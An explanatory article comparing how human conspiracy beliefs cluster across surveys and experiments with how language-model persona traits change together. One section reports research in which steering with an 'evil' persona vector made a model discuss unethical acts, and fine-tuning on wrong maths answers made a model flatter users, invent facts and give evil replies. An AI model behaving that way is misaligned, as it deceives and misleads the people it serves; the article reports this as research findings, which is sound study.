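# Do Language Model Persona Traits Cluster the Way Human Conspiracist Beliefs Do?

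## What does it mean for beliefs or traits to cluster?

Conspiracism is a general readiness to explain events as secret plots by powerful groups. People vary in this readiness, and someone who accepts one conspiracy theory is more likely than others to accept a second. Surveys also link these beliefs to distrust of elites and to antisocial traits such as narcissism. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show a superficially similar pattern. A model displays a persona, a character with its own traits, opinions and manner, and when researchers change one trait, others often change too.

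Both patterns are called clustering, but the word has two meanings. It can mean that individuals who have one trait tend to have another, or that changing one trait changes another. Either can be true without the other, and most of the difficulty in comparing people with models comes from confusing the two meanings.

### Static and dynamic constraint

In political science, Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes "bound together by some form of constraint or functional interdependence", and distinguished static from dynamic constraint. Static constraint is how well one belief predicts another across people at one moment. If an American of Converse's day opposed expanding Social Security, one could guess that the same person opposed nationalising industry and steeply progressive taxes. Dynamic constraint is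 how far a change in one belief changes others. Converse imagined a voter who favours a policy and likes a party that they know backs it. If the party reverses its position and the voter can no longer deny the reversal, the voter has to change their view of either the party or the policy.

Converse thought that logic did rather little to bind beliefs together. It is incoherent to want higher spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget all at once, yet Americans who favoured more welfare spending also tended to insist more on tax cuts. He thought social transmission mattered more. A small number of people work out which ideas belong together, and everyone else receives the ideas in packages, learning "what goes with what" but often not why. A population that has learned its beliefs this way will show static constraint even if none of its members would revise one belief on giving up another.

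### Correlations and a hidden factor

Static constraint is easy to measure. Suppose a survey asks people how far they agree that a conspiracy killed President Kennedy, that a "deep state" operates inside the US government, and that somebody is hiding the dangers of genetically modified food. Enders, Uscinski and colleagues (2021) put these three claims to 2,023 Americans in *Do Conspiracy Beliefs Form a Belief System?*, and between 43 and 45 per cent agreed with each. The correlations that follow are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

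A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two answers have no linear relationship. A correlation matrix is a table of the correlations between every pair of questions. In this example, the correlation might be 0.56 between the Kennedy and deep-state answers, 0.48 between Kennedy and food, and 0.42 between deep state and food.

Factor analysis asks whether one unobserved quantity could account for all three numbers. Call it F. The model treats each answer as a multiple of F plus a remainder that has nothing to do with the other answers:

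answer = loading × F + remainder

When the answers and F are standardized, an answer's loading is its correlation with F. Two answers have only F in common, so the correlation between them must equal the product of their loadings. If the loadings are 0.8 for Kennedy, 0.7 for the deep state and 0.6 for food, the correlations are 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between Kennedy and the deep state, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 between Kennedy and food, and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 between the deep state and food. *Do COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs Form a Monological Belief System?* reports similar loadings, from 0.40 to 0.73, for eleven conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19 on a single factor.

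A researcher who finds such a pattern will usually call F "conspiracism" and treat it as a latent factor, an unobserved common cause of the answers. The perfect fit in this example is not evidence of a common cause, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. With twenty beliefs, twenty loadings have to reproduce 190 correlations, so the model can fit badly, and a good fit is some evidence for it.

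### The same matrix from a network

In a belief network, the beliefs influence one another directly, without F. Someone who becomes convinced that a deep state exists finds it easier to believe in a plot against Kennedy, and vice versa. The sociologist Ted Goertzel had something like this in mind in 1994 when he called conspiracist thinking "monological", with each belief serving as evidence for the rest.

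The strength of each link is the partial correlation between two beliefs, which is what remains of their correlation after removing the part that runs through the third belief. In the example, the partial correlations are 0.45 between Kennedy and the deep state, 0.33 between Kennedy and food, and 0.21 between the deep state and food. A network with these three links reproduces the correlation matrix exactly, so we have no reason from the survey alone to prefer either account.

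The same ambiguity arises with more than three beliefs. *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2017) proved a broad equivalence between the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets, and the latent-factor models that psychologists use for yes-or-no answers. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) added selection as a third account with the same mathematics. If a sample consists mostly of people who answer every question alike, perhaps because the researcher recruited from a forum for believers and a forum for debunkers, beliefs with no connection in the wider population will correlate in the sample.

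Williams, Marques and colleagues (2022), in *Why are beliefs in different conspiracy theories positively correlated across individuals?*, compared a one-factor model with a network model on the answers of 1,553 American adults. The network model fitted better by preregistered criteria. This counts against a single factor, but it is much weaker evidence that the beliefs influence one another, because a model with several factors can also match a network's correlations.

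### What happens when somebody pushes

An intervention can distinguish the two accounts. Marsman and colleagues point out that changing one belief from outside will change the others if the beliefs form a network, but not if they only share a common cause. The clearest case is what *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* calls an ideal intervention, which changes its target without directly affecting anything else.

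Suppose that something raises belief in the Kennedy plot by one standard deviation and holds it there. In a network with symmetrical links, the deep-state belief settles 0.56 standard deviations higher, with 0.47 coming directly from the Kennedy belief and 0.09 through the food belief. Under a latent factor model, the deep-state belief does not change unless whatever raised the Kennedy belief also raised the factor itself. A documentary about Kennedy could do this by making its viewers more suspicious of powerful people generally.

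| What the push acts on | Kennedy plot | Deep state | Hidden food dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy belief, in a belief network | +1.00 | +0.56 | +0.48 |
| Kennedy belief only, under a latent factor | +1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| The latent factor itself | +1.00 | +0.88 | +0.75 |

The test is therefore more informative when the other beliefs don't change, which is evidence against a network with links this strong. If they do change, either account may be right, because few real interventions are known to have left the factor unaffected. Marsman and colleagues add that if changing one belief can in turn change the factor, the test can't distinguish the two accounts.

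Experiments of this kind on ordinary political opinions have mostly found that shifting one opinion does little to shift others. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, recruited 2,181 members of a political and professional elite (congressional staff, journalists, people in finance) and two online samples of the general public, 5,525 people in all. Participants read either nothing or one of four libertarian opinion pieces, on railway funding, a flat tax, veterans' healthcare or the regulation of Wall Street, and then answered questions on all four subjects. The pieces moved opinion on their own subject by 0.22 standard deviations among the elite, and by about 0.42 and 0.25 in the two public samples. Opinion on the other three subjects moved by an average of 0.02 or less in every sample. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)*, a note on the later journal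 version, corrects the average effect on the other subjects from 1.4 to −1.7 per cent of the effect on the piece's own subject.

This result is somewhat less decisive than it looks. In the public samples, opinions on different subjects barely correlated to begin with (0.06 and 0.00), so a network would also have produced almost no movement. Among the elite, the cross-subject correlation was 0.22. By the reasoning in the table, a network would then carry over about a fifth of the push, which falls within the interval around the elite estimate (−26 to 26 per cent).

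A second experiment by Coppock and Green used questions whose answers correlated more strongly, at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. In a replication with 2,954 people, mentioning employers' religious convictions raised agreement that employers may refuse to hire gay people by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale. Answers to three related seven-point questions, on same-sex marriage and school prayer, moved by 0.05 points or less. This result is harder to explain with a network model. However, the treatment reworded the question, so some respondents may have been answering about a different kind of employer without changing their minds.

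Two further sets of experiments had conflicting results. *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* reports on 2,414 Americans who read facts about either income inequality or social mobility. Their beliefs about that subject shifted substantially, but their beliefs about the other did not, even when the text said that experts connect the two. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, found the opposite in two experiments with about 3,000 people each. When they changed participants' attitudes to terrorism, crime or banking, other attitudes also changed, typically more if they were closer to the target attitude in a network estimated beforehand.

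Dynamic constraint in political opinion probably exists in some cases, but a researcher cannot infer it from a correlation. Where static constraint is strong and dynamic constraint is weak, Converse's packages are the obvious explanation. Coppock and Green suggest a related explanation for their elite sample, whose members may hold matching opinions because other people criticize them for inconsistency.

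### Three ways to change a model

With language models, interventions are cheap, and researchers use three kinds.

A prompt is text that the model reads before it answers. A developer can begin with a system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model to play a suspicious character or hold a particular opinion. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so its effect lasts only while the text is in the model's input.

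Researchers steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its internal activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. A direction that corresponds to a trait is called a persona vector. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes such vectors in two small open models for evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). The researchers found each vector by comparing activations with and without the trait. When they added the "evil" vector, the model began to talk about unethical acts.

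Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small set of examples. It changes the model's weights, and the change persists in every later conversation unless someone reverses it. In one test, Anthropic fine-tuned a model on wrong answers to mathematics questions. Afterwards the model made up facts, as one might expect, but it also flattered users and gave evil replies.

The last result is an example of spillover, in which changing one trait or opinion also changes another that wasn't targeted. Coppock and Green measure spillover in people as the ratio of off-target to on-target change. The same ratio can describe a model if the two traits are on comparable scales.

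We can't assume that any of the three methods is an ideal intervention. Telling a model to believe that the moon landings were faked may change only that belief, or it may make the model adopt the whole character of someone who would hold it. A persona vector contains whatever differed between the two sets of responses used to compute it, which may be more than the trait it is named for. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once. So a model whose traits all change together could fit either the first or the third row of the table.

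### Many people once, one model many times

Most of the evidence on people comes from comparing many individuals at one time, while most of the evidence on models comes from changing one model in many ways. The first kind measures static constraint and the second measures dynamic constraint, and the two can have opposite signs. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with the textbook example of speed and accuracy. People who respond faster also tend to be more accurate, but a person who tries to respond faster makes more mistakes.

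The same problem arises with political attitudes. Brandt and Morgan (2021), in *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems*, followed people in the Netherlands and the United States over periods from six months to ten years. They separated correlations between people from correlations within a person over time, which measure whether someone's attitudes rise and fall together. The between-person correlations were larger, and some had the opposite sign. Results from one-off surveys were closest to the between-person correlations, so these surveys describe how people differ but are a poor guide to how any one person's beliefs are related.

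So a correlation of 0.5 between two traits in a survey does not imply that pushing a model towards one will move the other half as far. Steering and fine-tuning experiments are better compared with experiments on people, such as the one with the opinion pieces, but there are far fewer of those than there are surveys. A survey is better compared with a questionnaire given to many different models, though it is not obvious what should count as an individual when models learn from much the same text and a single model can take on many personas. One practical advantage of models as subjects is that a researcher can ask the same model the same questions with and without the change, starting from an identical state each time, whereas a person who has read an opinion piece cannot be returned to their earlier state.

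## Do people who accept one conspiracy theory accept others?

Generally they do, though the link between any two theories is often weak. Goertzel knew of no earlier study of the question when he wrote *Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (1994). In April 1992, soon after the film *JFK* revived interest in the Kennedy assassination, his students telephoned 348 residents of south-western New Jersey and asked about ten theories. Sixty-nine per cent thought a conspiracy had killed Kennedy, 41 per cent thought the Air Force was hiding evidence of flying saucers, and 10 per cent thought the government had deliberately spread AIDS among black Americans. Only 6 per cent thought none of the ten was even probably true.

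All 45 correlations between the answers were positive. They ranged from 0.03, between the claims about flying saucers and a Japanese plot against the American economy, to 0.78, between the claims that the government had spread AIDS among gay people and among black people. The average was 0.28, or 0.25 without the three correlations among the AIDS theories, which are nearly the same accusation. At 0.25, one answer accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in another. Belief in the Kennedy plot, the most popular of the ten, predicted the others particularly poorly, with an average correlation of 0.15. Although many of the correlations were weak, the ten answers together formed a usable scale. They ranked people fairly consistently, and a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance.

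Some of the correlation between beliefs came from differences between groups. Several of the theories were about plots against black Americans, and black respondents were much more likely to believe them. If one group scores higher than another on two beliefs, the beliefs will correlate in the combined sample even if they are unrelated within each group. But the first factor accounted for 32.5 per cent of the variance among white respondents and 39.9 per cent among black respondents when each group was analysed separately, so group differences cannot fully explain the correlation.

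Goertzel explained the correlations by proposing that conspiracist thinking is "monological", meaning that the more conspiracy theories a person already accepts, the more likely a new one seems. His example was the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. He argued that African Americans who knew about the study were more willing to believe that AIDS was also a plot. He contrasted monological thinking with "dialogical" thinking, which responds to facts about the particular case, and he allowed that some conspiracy theorists think that way. But his interviewers never asked people for their reasons, and a general distrust of authority could explain the correlations equally well.

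Later surveys have mostly found the same pattern, at varying strengths. *Do COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs Form a Monological Belief System?* reports correlations of 0.11 to 0.63 among eleven theories about the pandemic, from a survey of 3,019 Americans in April 2020. The first factor accounted for about as much variance as four of the eleven questions (an eigenvalue of 3.96), and the second for only as much as half a question. Those theories all concerned one event, so attitudes to the pandemic may have contributed to the correlations. Dagnall, Drinkwater and colleagues (2015), in *Conspiracy theory and cognitive style*, asked 223 volunteers in England about ten varied subjects, including the moon landings, the death of Elvis Presley and climate change, and found correlations of 0.23 to 0.61. The pattern was weaker in Serbia, where Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković (2019), in *How (Ir)rational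 Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, asked 252 school and university students about sixteen theories and found that one component accounted for only 24 per cent of the variance.

### Scales that name no conspiracy

Questionnaires about specific conspiracy theories go out of date and work poorly outside the country they were written for. For example, few people outside the former Yugoslavia have a view on whether a double replaced its president, Josip Broz Tito, during the Second World War. Psychologists have therefore written scales of conspiracism that don't mention particular events.

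In *Measuring Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, Brotherton, French and Pickering (2013) narrowed 75 statements to the 15 in the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale. One statement, as quoted in *Evaluating the psychometric properties of the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale*, is that "a small, secret group of people" makes all major world decisions, such as going to war. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (definitely not true) to 5 (definitely true). The statements cover five themes: government wrongdoing, secret global rulers, alien cover-ups, hidden threats to personal wellbeing, and control of information. Researchers disagree about whether these belong on one dimension or several.

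The Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire has only five statements. Bruder, Haffke and colleagues (2013) introduced it in English, German and Turkish in *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*. In the version that Lukić and colleagues adapted, one statement is "There are secret organizations that greatly influence political decisions." *Contemporary trends in psychological research on conspiracy beliefs*, a systematic review, found that these two scales were the most widely used, in 62 and 57 studies respectively.

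Scores on such scales seem fairly stable. *Factors affecting conspiracy theory endorsement in paranoia* cites a correlation of 0.84 between the first and second scores of 133 people who took the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire twice. General scales also predict belief in specific theories, though some do so better than others. *Girl in the cellar* cites a correlation of 0.88 between the generic beliefs scale and a list of well-known theories. The Serbian students' scores on the shorter questionnaire correlated at only 0.49 with their belief in the sixteen theories.

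One reason may be that people can easily agree with some of the shorter questionnaire's statements without believing in any plot. For example, 91 per cent of the Serbian students agreed that politicians usually hide their true motives, which could reflect either conspiracism or ordinary distrust of politicians.

### Dead and alive

If conspiracy theories correlate because each is evidence for the next, theories that contradict each other should not correlate. *Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012) tested this by asking 137 psychology students at a British university to rate theories about the death of Princess Diana in a car crash. Students who believed more strongly that Diana had faked her death also tended to believe more strongly that business enemies of her companion's family had killed her (a correlation of 0.25). The correlation between a faked death and murder by a rogue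 cell of British intelligence was 0.15, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Belief in the rogue cell had a strong negative correlation with belief that the death was an accident (−0.75), so the students were not simply agreeing with every statement.

In a second study, Wood and colleagues surveyed 102 students about the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. Belief that he was already dead before the raid correlated at 0.21 with belief that he was still alive. Both beliefs also correlated positively with the belief that the Obama administration was hiding something about the raid. Once the researchers controlled for that belief, one theory no longer predicted the other. They concluded that people who accept one conspiracy theory tend to accept others because of broader beliefs, such as a conviction that the authorities lie, and that the theories do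 not need to support one another directly.

This explanation uses Goertzel's word "monological" but not his mechanism. Belief in a cover-up takes the place of the latent factor. But the statistical control cannot establish that belief in a cover-up came first, because someone who had already decided that bin Laden was alive would have to conclude that the administration was hiding something.

The finding became a popular illustration of how irrational conspiracy theorists are, but a positive correlation between ratings of two theories doesn't require anybody to believe both, or even one. Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems*, pointed out that the average rating of the faked-death theory was 1.52 on a seven-point scale. In such a sample, a person who answers 2 is more credulous than average but still firmly disagrees with the theory.

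### Correlation through shared disbelief

Suppose 100 people rate two conspiracy theories about Princess Diana's death from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eighty accept that she died in an accident. Of these, 60 strongly disagree with both theories, and 20, who generally give milder answers, merely disagree with both. The remaining 20 reject the official account, and each favours one theory over the other.

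| People | Official account | Somebody murdered her | She faked her death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Accept | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | Accept | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | Reject | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | Reject | 2 | 4 |

The average answer to each question is 1.6. To find the correlation, we multiply each person's difference from one average by their difference from the other, take the mean of these products, and divide it by the variance, which is 0.84 for both questions. The 60 firm sceptics are 0.6 below average on both questions, so each contributes −0.6 × −0.6 = 0.36. The mean over all 100 people is 0.44, so the correlation is 0.44 / 0.84 = 0.52.

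Nobody in the table agrees with both theories. Among the 20 people who reject the official account, the correlation is −1. If we record only whether people agree with each theory, the correlation across all 100 people is also slightly negative, at −0.11. The positive correlation arises because the sceptics give both theories low scores, while people who reject the official account are a little less dismissive than the sceptics even of the theory they don't hold.

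*Just Dead, Not Alive* (van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies of 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, using 28 pairs of conspiracy theories that the researchers considered contradictory. Participants were asked whether they accepted the official account of each event. The correlation between belief in the two theories in a pair was 0.40 overall and 0.43 among people who accepted the official account, but −0.13 among people who rejected it. Among those who rejected it, the correlation was −0.25 for pairs that differed on whether somebody was dead and close to zero for the other pairs.

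The result varied a good deal by topic. Among Britons who doubted that Hitler killed himself, belief that he escaped to Argentina correlated at −0.64 with belief that the Russians killed him. But among Dutch participants who rejected the official position on climate change, belief that the climate is not changing correlated at +0.33 with belief that it is changing for natural reasons.

The correlation of −0.13 probably understates the link between rival theories, because people were split by their view of the official account. Many people reject an official account because they find some alternative attractive, so those who reject it are likely to accept at least one rival theory. In a sample selected that way, two theories will tend to be negatively correlated even if they are unrelated in the wider population. The result is still good evidence that the overall correlation of 0.40 does not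 come mainly from people who believe both theories.

The same objection could apply to theories that don't conflict. Van Prooijen and colleagues thought it plausible that, among conspiracy theorists, belief in one theory predicts belief in another less well than researchers usually assume. Bellingtier (2023) raised the same question in a short *Social Psychology* commentary on their work. Goertzel's figures partly fit this suspicion, since the AIDS theories, which most people rejected, had some of the strongest correlations, and the Kennedy theory, which most people accepted, had some of the weakest. But the AIDS theories also share a subject, which could explain why their correlations were strong.

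None of this removes the static constraint. People who dismiss every conspiracy theory differ from people who don't, and a scale that separates the two groups measures a real difference. But the scale may be worse at predicting which other theories a believer accepts.

### Do believers contradict themselves?

Some people do endorse two rival theories at once. In the COVID-19 survey, about half the respondents thought China had probably or definitely made the virus as a biological weapon, and about half thought China had probably or definitely released it by accident. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about 25 per cent of respondents would have accepted both, but 34 per cent did. Shared low ratings like those in the table cannot explain this overlap, because these respondents said "probably" or "definitely" to both theories.

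Whether that is irrational depends on what "probably" means to a respondent and on whether the two claims really conflict. Lukić and colleagues distinguished pairs of theories that are probably exclusive, meaning both could be true in some unlikely scenario, from pairs that are necessarily exclusive. They removed the midpoint from their answer scale so that undecided students had to lean one way.

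| Pair of theories | Type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HIV made in the USA / in Europe | Probably exclusive | 0.58 |
| HIV made in the USA / in Africa | Probably exclusive | 0.28 |
| HIV made in Europe / in Africa | Probably exclusive | 0.17 |
| Tito an American spy / a Russian spy | Probably exclusive | 0.23 |
| Milošević murdered / faked his death | Necessarily exclusive | 0.06 |
| Arkan murdered / faked his death | Necessarily exclusive | −0.27 |

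Slobodan Milošević, the former Serbian president, died in prison during his trial for war crimes, and a gunman shot Arkan, a Serbian paramilitary leader, in a hotel lobby in 2000. Forty-two per cent of the students agreed with more than one origin for HIV, but only 2 per cent agreed with both theories about Milošević and 9 per cent with both about Arkan. With only two pairs of theories that could not both be true, this is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is consistent with the larger studies by van Prooijen and colleagues.

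The researchers then interviewed 26 students who had endorsed conflicting theories and asked how both could be true. On HIV, students typically answered that somebody had made the virus deliberately and that where it was made was a detail. On Arkan and Milošević, they said that either theory might be right. By agreeing with a theory on the questionnaire, they had meant that it was possible. Hagen thinks we should read the bin Laden study the same way. He borrows an example from the philosopher Lee Basham. If you have lost your keys, you can strongly suspect that they are in the front door and also strongly suspect that they are in the kitchen, without believing that they are in both places.

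This defence has a limit, because nobody can reasonably be 90 per cent sure of each of two theories that cannot both be true. In *Still very much dead and alive*, Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026) used this limit to measure incoherence. They agreed that correlations cannot settle the dispute, but they rejected the category of "probably exclusive" theories, since two claims either can both be true or cannot. The claims about Tito, for example, could both be true if he was a double agent. If two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities must add up to no more than 1. Miani and colleagues converted the ratings of 8,590 people in eight earlier studies into probabilities and counted a person as incoherent if the sum exceeded 1. Fifty-eight per cent of people high in conspiracism were incoherent on at least one pair, against 11 per cent of people low in it.

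These percentages depend heavily on how answers are converted to numbers. On a five-point scale, "strongly agree" becomes 1 and "disagree" becomes 0.25, so a person who is certain that Diana was murdered and disagrees, but not strongly, that she faked her death counts as incoherent. By a stricter standard, on average under 3 per cent of participants in the studies by van Prooijen and colleagues endorsed both of two rival theories.

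In a new experiment, Miani and colleagues avoided the conversion by asking for explicit probabilities from 0 to 100. They gave 469 Americans short accounts of invented events. In one story, a politician's eight-year-old daughter vanishes from a ski school and returns three days later. Some participants judged two conspiratorial explanations (her father hid her to misuse public funds, or she had escaped from people who were forcing her to work), and others judged two innocent ones (she fell from a cliff, or an avalanche caught her). People higher in conspiracism were more likely to give the two conspiratorial explanations a total above 100, and their totals exceeded 100 by more. Conspiracism made no clear difference when both explanations were innocent.

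Participants also judged some explanations alongside their direct denials, where the two probabilities should add up to exactly 100. People higher in conspiracism broke this rule more often, whether or not the explanation involved a plot. So they seem to be somewhat less careful about consistency in general, and also to overrate any explanation that involves a plot. The second tendency is close to what Wood and colleagues proposed. It can't come from having heard the theories before, because the events were invented. But giving two incompatible explanations 60 per cent each only means overestimating at least one of them, which is a milder fault than believing that somebody is both dead and alive.

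### How believers connect their theories

Even when people treat one conspiracy theory as evidence for another, their reasoning may be ordinary. Hagen compares it to treating al-Qaeda's bombing of American embassies as a reason to suspect al-Qaeda of the September 11 attacks. People who trust official accounts also judge new cases by old ones. The strength of such reasoning depends on whether the earlier beliefs are true, which a correlation between beliefs does not show.

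Franks, Bangerter and colleagues (2017) interviewed 21 people for *Beyond "Monologicality"?* to learn how believers themselves connect their theories. Several people refused to talk to university researchers, and someone at a protest assaulted a team member who had asked for an interview. The researchers eventually recruited most participants through the webmasters of online communities, with an invitation addressed to "truth seekers" that avoided the term "conspiracy theory".

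They sorted the participants into five types. One person felt that something was wrong with society but had no interest in conspiracy theories. Two thought particular theories might be true but suspended judgement. One of these two found the mainstream account of September 11 unbelievable but dismissed as nonsense the British writer David Icke's claim that reptilian aliens control the world. One person believed in a single conspiracy, a cover-up of chemicals in aircraft trails, and was undecided about the others.

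Only the other 17 had what Franks and colleagues call a monological worldview. For seven of them, distrust of official accounts had spread from one case to another. One first doubted the legal arguments for the Iraq War, then the official accounts of September 11 and the 2005 London bombings, and concluded that "we can no longer trust our government". This is fairly close to what Goertzel described, although people's recollections of how their beliefs developed are weak evidence about causes. The other ten believed that supernatural or alien powers controlled events, and their distrust of governments may have followed from that belief. Even these 17 were suspicious of some alternative explanations as well as official ones.

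This sample probably has a much higher proportion of monological believers than a group of people who endorse a theory or two in a survey. Communities of self-described truth seekers attract people for whom conspiracies are a central interest. The researchers found their first three participants, all of whom had attended one of Icke's talks, through his website and a personal contact.

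## Is there one conspiracist cluster or several dimensions?

The number of dimensions depends on what a survey asks about. Agreement with general statements about secret power behaves like a single trait, which correlates with populism and a view of politics as good against evil. Describing beliefs about particular plots takes at least two dimensions, because many of those plots involve one political party. The main evidence on both points comes from one group of American researchers, who asked the same people about plots, parties and their own antisocial tendencies.

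### The anti-establishment dimension

Commentators often blame conspiracy theories and political violence in the United States on growing hostility between left and right. *American Politics in Two Dimensions* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2021) proposes a second source, an anti-establishment orientation. People with this orientation see politics as a struggle between the people and a corrupt establishment, while others see it mainly as a contest between left and right. The orientation combines conspiracism with populism, which sets ordinary people against a self-serving elite, and with Manichean thinking, which treats politics as a fight between good and evil.

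In the summer of 2019 they asked 2,000 American adults to rate eight statements about these ideas on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Four more questions covered left-right politics: which party people identified with, how liberal or conservative they considered themselves, and how warmly they felt towards each party. Factor analysis of the twelve answers produced two factors, with these loadings (the wording is shortened).

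| Question | Anti-establishment factor | Left-right factor |
|---|---|---|
| *Conspiracism:* A few people will always run things | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Voters do not know who really runs the country | 0.72 | −0.04 |
| Small secret groups control wars, recessions and elections | 0.74 | −0.05 |
| Secret plots control much of our lives | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| *Populism:* Ordinary people's opinion is worth more than that of experts and politicians | 0.38 | 0.17 |
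| People with many diplomas do not know what makes the world go round | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Nobody can trust official government accounts | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| *Manichean thinking:* Politics is a battle between good and evil | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| *Left-right:* Party identity | −0.02 | 0.91 |
| Liberal or conservative identity | −0.03 | 0.72 |
| Warmth towards the Democratic Party | 0.03 | −0.75 |
| Warmth towards the Republican Party | 0.03 | 0.73 |

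The two factors are about equally strong, with eigenvalues of 2.95 and 2.64. The researchers initially required the factors to be uncorrelated. When they dropped that requirement, the correlation was only 0.066, so a person's position on one factor accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation in the other.

Some of the eight anti-establishment statements are more closely related than others. Their loadings imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the two conspiracist statements that load most strongly, 0.41 between the statements about secret plots and the battle between good and evil, and 0.29 between the statements about secret plots and the worth of ordinary people's opinions. Conspiracism is the core of this dimension, and populism is more weakly related to it.

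The wording probably accounts for some of the overlap. Uscinski and colleagues count distrust of official government accounts as populism, but the same statement would fit just as well in a conspiracism scale. Their results held when they repeated the analyses without the four conspiracist statements, using only the other four anti-establishment statements. The question format is a harder problem, because all eight anti-establishment questions ask for agreement and the four left-right questions do not. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which would raise the correlations among the eight answers and help to separate them from the other four.

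The same two factors appeared in a March 2020 survey of 2,023 adults and in an October 2020 survey of 2,015 adults, which included more questions about populism.

### Antisocial traits and outsider candidates

The 2019 survey also measured the dark triad, three antisocial traits that are correlated in people: narcissism (a craving for admiration and special treatment), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy (callousness and a lack of remorse, labeled sociopathy in the paper). Anti-establishment orientation correlated at 0.19 with narcissism, 0.22 with Machiavellianism, 0.25 with psychopathy and 0.26 with support for political violence. Left-right position had almost no relationship with any of these four measures, and the largest correlation was −0.05.

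Uscinski and colleagues call the correlations with the dark triad moderate, which may overstate them. Education, income and age have correlations nearly as large (−0.17, −0.19 and −0.17), and the correlations for antisocial traits are not adjusted for them. For example, if younger people are both more callous and more hostile to the establishment, age explains part of the correlation with psychopathy. Few respondents scored near the top on any dark triad trait, and the researchers accept that some people turn against the establishment because of legitimate complaints.

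In the survey, people at either end of the left-right scale scored lower on most measures of antisocial traits than people nearer the middle. The results therefore don't support the idea that these traits are typical of the far left or far right.

The March 2020 survey asked people to rate Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Joe Biden, who were all running for president, from 0 to 100. Trump and Sanders disagree about most policies, but both campaigned against the establishment. Among people with the same left-right position and background, Trump's predicted rating rose from 35 at the lowest anti-establishment score to 50 at the highest, and Sanders's rose from 44 to 55. Biden's did not change significantly. Left-right position mattered more than anti-establishment score for all three candidates.

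Uscinski and colleagues think the two dimensions are normally separate but that a politician can make them correlate. A candidate who talks about plots and betrayal may attract anti-establishment voters to one party, making conspiracism look left-wing or right-wing. The researchers call their evidence for this only suggestive, since a few surveys cannot show that a dimension has moved. If they are right, the near-zero correlation describes the United States around 2020 and may not hold elsewhere or later.

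### A map of twenty theories

Enders and colleagues used the same March 2020 survey, so their results are not independent of the ones above. They used multidimensional scaling, which turns differences into distances on a map, to study how beliefs in twenty conspiracy theories are organized. For each pair of theories, they calculated how far apart people's answers were on average. They then arranged twenty points so that theories with similar answers lay close together. In their version of the method, only the order of the distances matters. If answers about vaccines and 5G are more alike than answers about vaccines and President Kennedy, the first pair should lie closer together.

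Forcing the points into too few dimensions distorts the distances. Three theories cannot all be equally far from one another on a line, but they can be at the corners of a triangle. A statistic called stress measures the distortion. It is 0 for a perfect fit, and by convention a value below 0.10 is good. For the twenty theories, stress was 0.246 with one dimension, 0.074 with two and 0.051 with three. Because the third dimension reduced stress only slightly, the researchers chose two.

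They then sorted the theories into six groups by their distances on the map. Each percentage is the share of people who agreed with that theory.

| Group | Theories |
|---|---|
| More popular with Republicans | Threat of coronavirus exaggerated to hurt Trump (29), Hillary Clinton gave Russia access to nuclear materials (28), climate change is a hoax (22), Barack Obama faked his citizenship (20) |
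| More popular with Democrats | Trump colluded with Russia (37), Trump is a Russian asset (37), Republicans stole three presidential elections (27) |
| Science and medicine | Coronavirus released on purpose (31), hidden dangers of vaccines (30), hidden dangers of 5G (26), AIDS spread on purpose (22) |
| Mostly about small secret groups | Hidden dangers of genetically modified food (45), Kennedy assassination (44), deep state (43), a single group rules the world (35), the Rothschild family controls governments (29) |
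| Most popular | The richest 1 per cent control the government (55), murder of the financier Jeffrey Epstein (50) |
| Least popular | Government staged school shootings (17), Holocaust deaths exaggerated (15) |

Enders and colleagues interpreted the map by finding the direction across it that best matched each of several outside measures. Party loyalty and ideology pointed one way. The dark triad traits, acceptance of violence and a habit of spreading false information online pointed at roughly a right angle to that. The theories about school shootings and the Holocaust lay furthest in this second, antisocial direction, and those about Epstein, the richest 1 per cent and Kennedy had the weakest association with it. The directions fitted closely, accounting for between 61 per cent (narcissism) and 98 per cent (party and ideology) of the variation among the twenty theories, but these percentages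 don't measure how much each trait explains differences among people.

The antisocial direction may partly reflect popularity, since it runs roughly from theories most people accept to theories few people accept. If everybody rated the Holocaust theory exactly two points below the Kennedy theory, the ratings would correlate perfectly, but the theories would still be far apart on the map. A single trait could therefore produce some of the second dimension if only the most conspiracist people accept the most extreme claims. It could not produce the gap between the theories Republicans prefer and those Democrats prefer.

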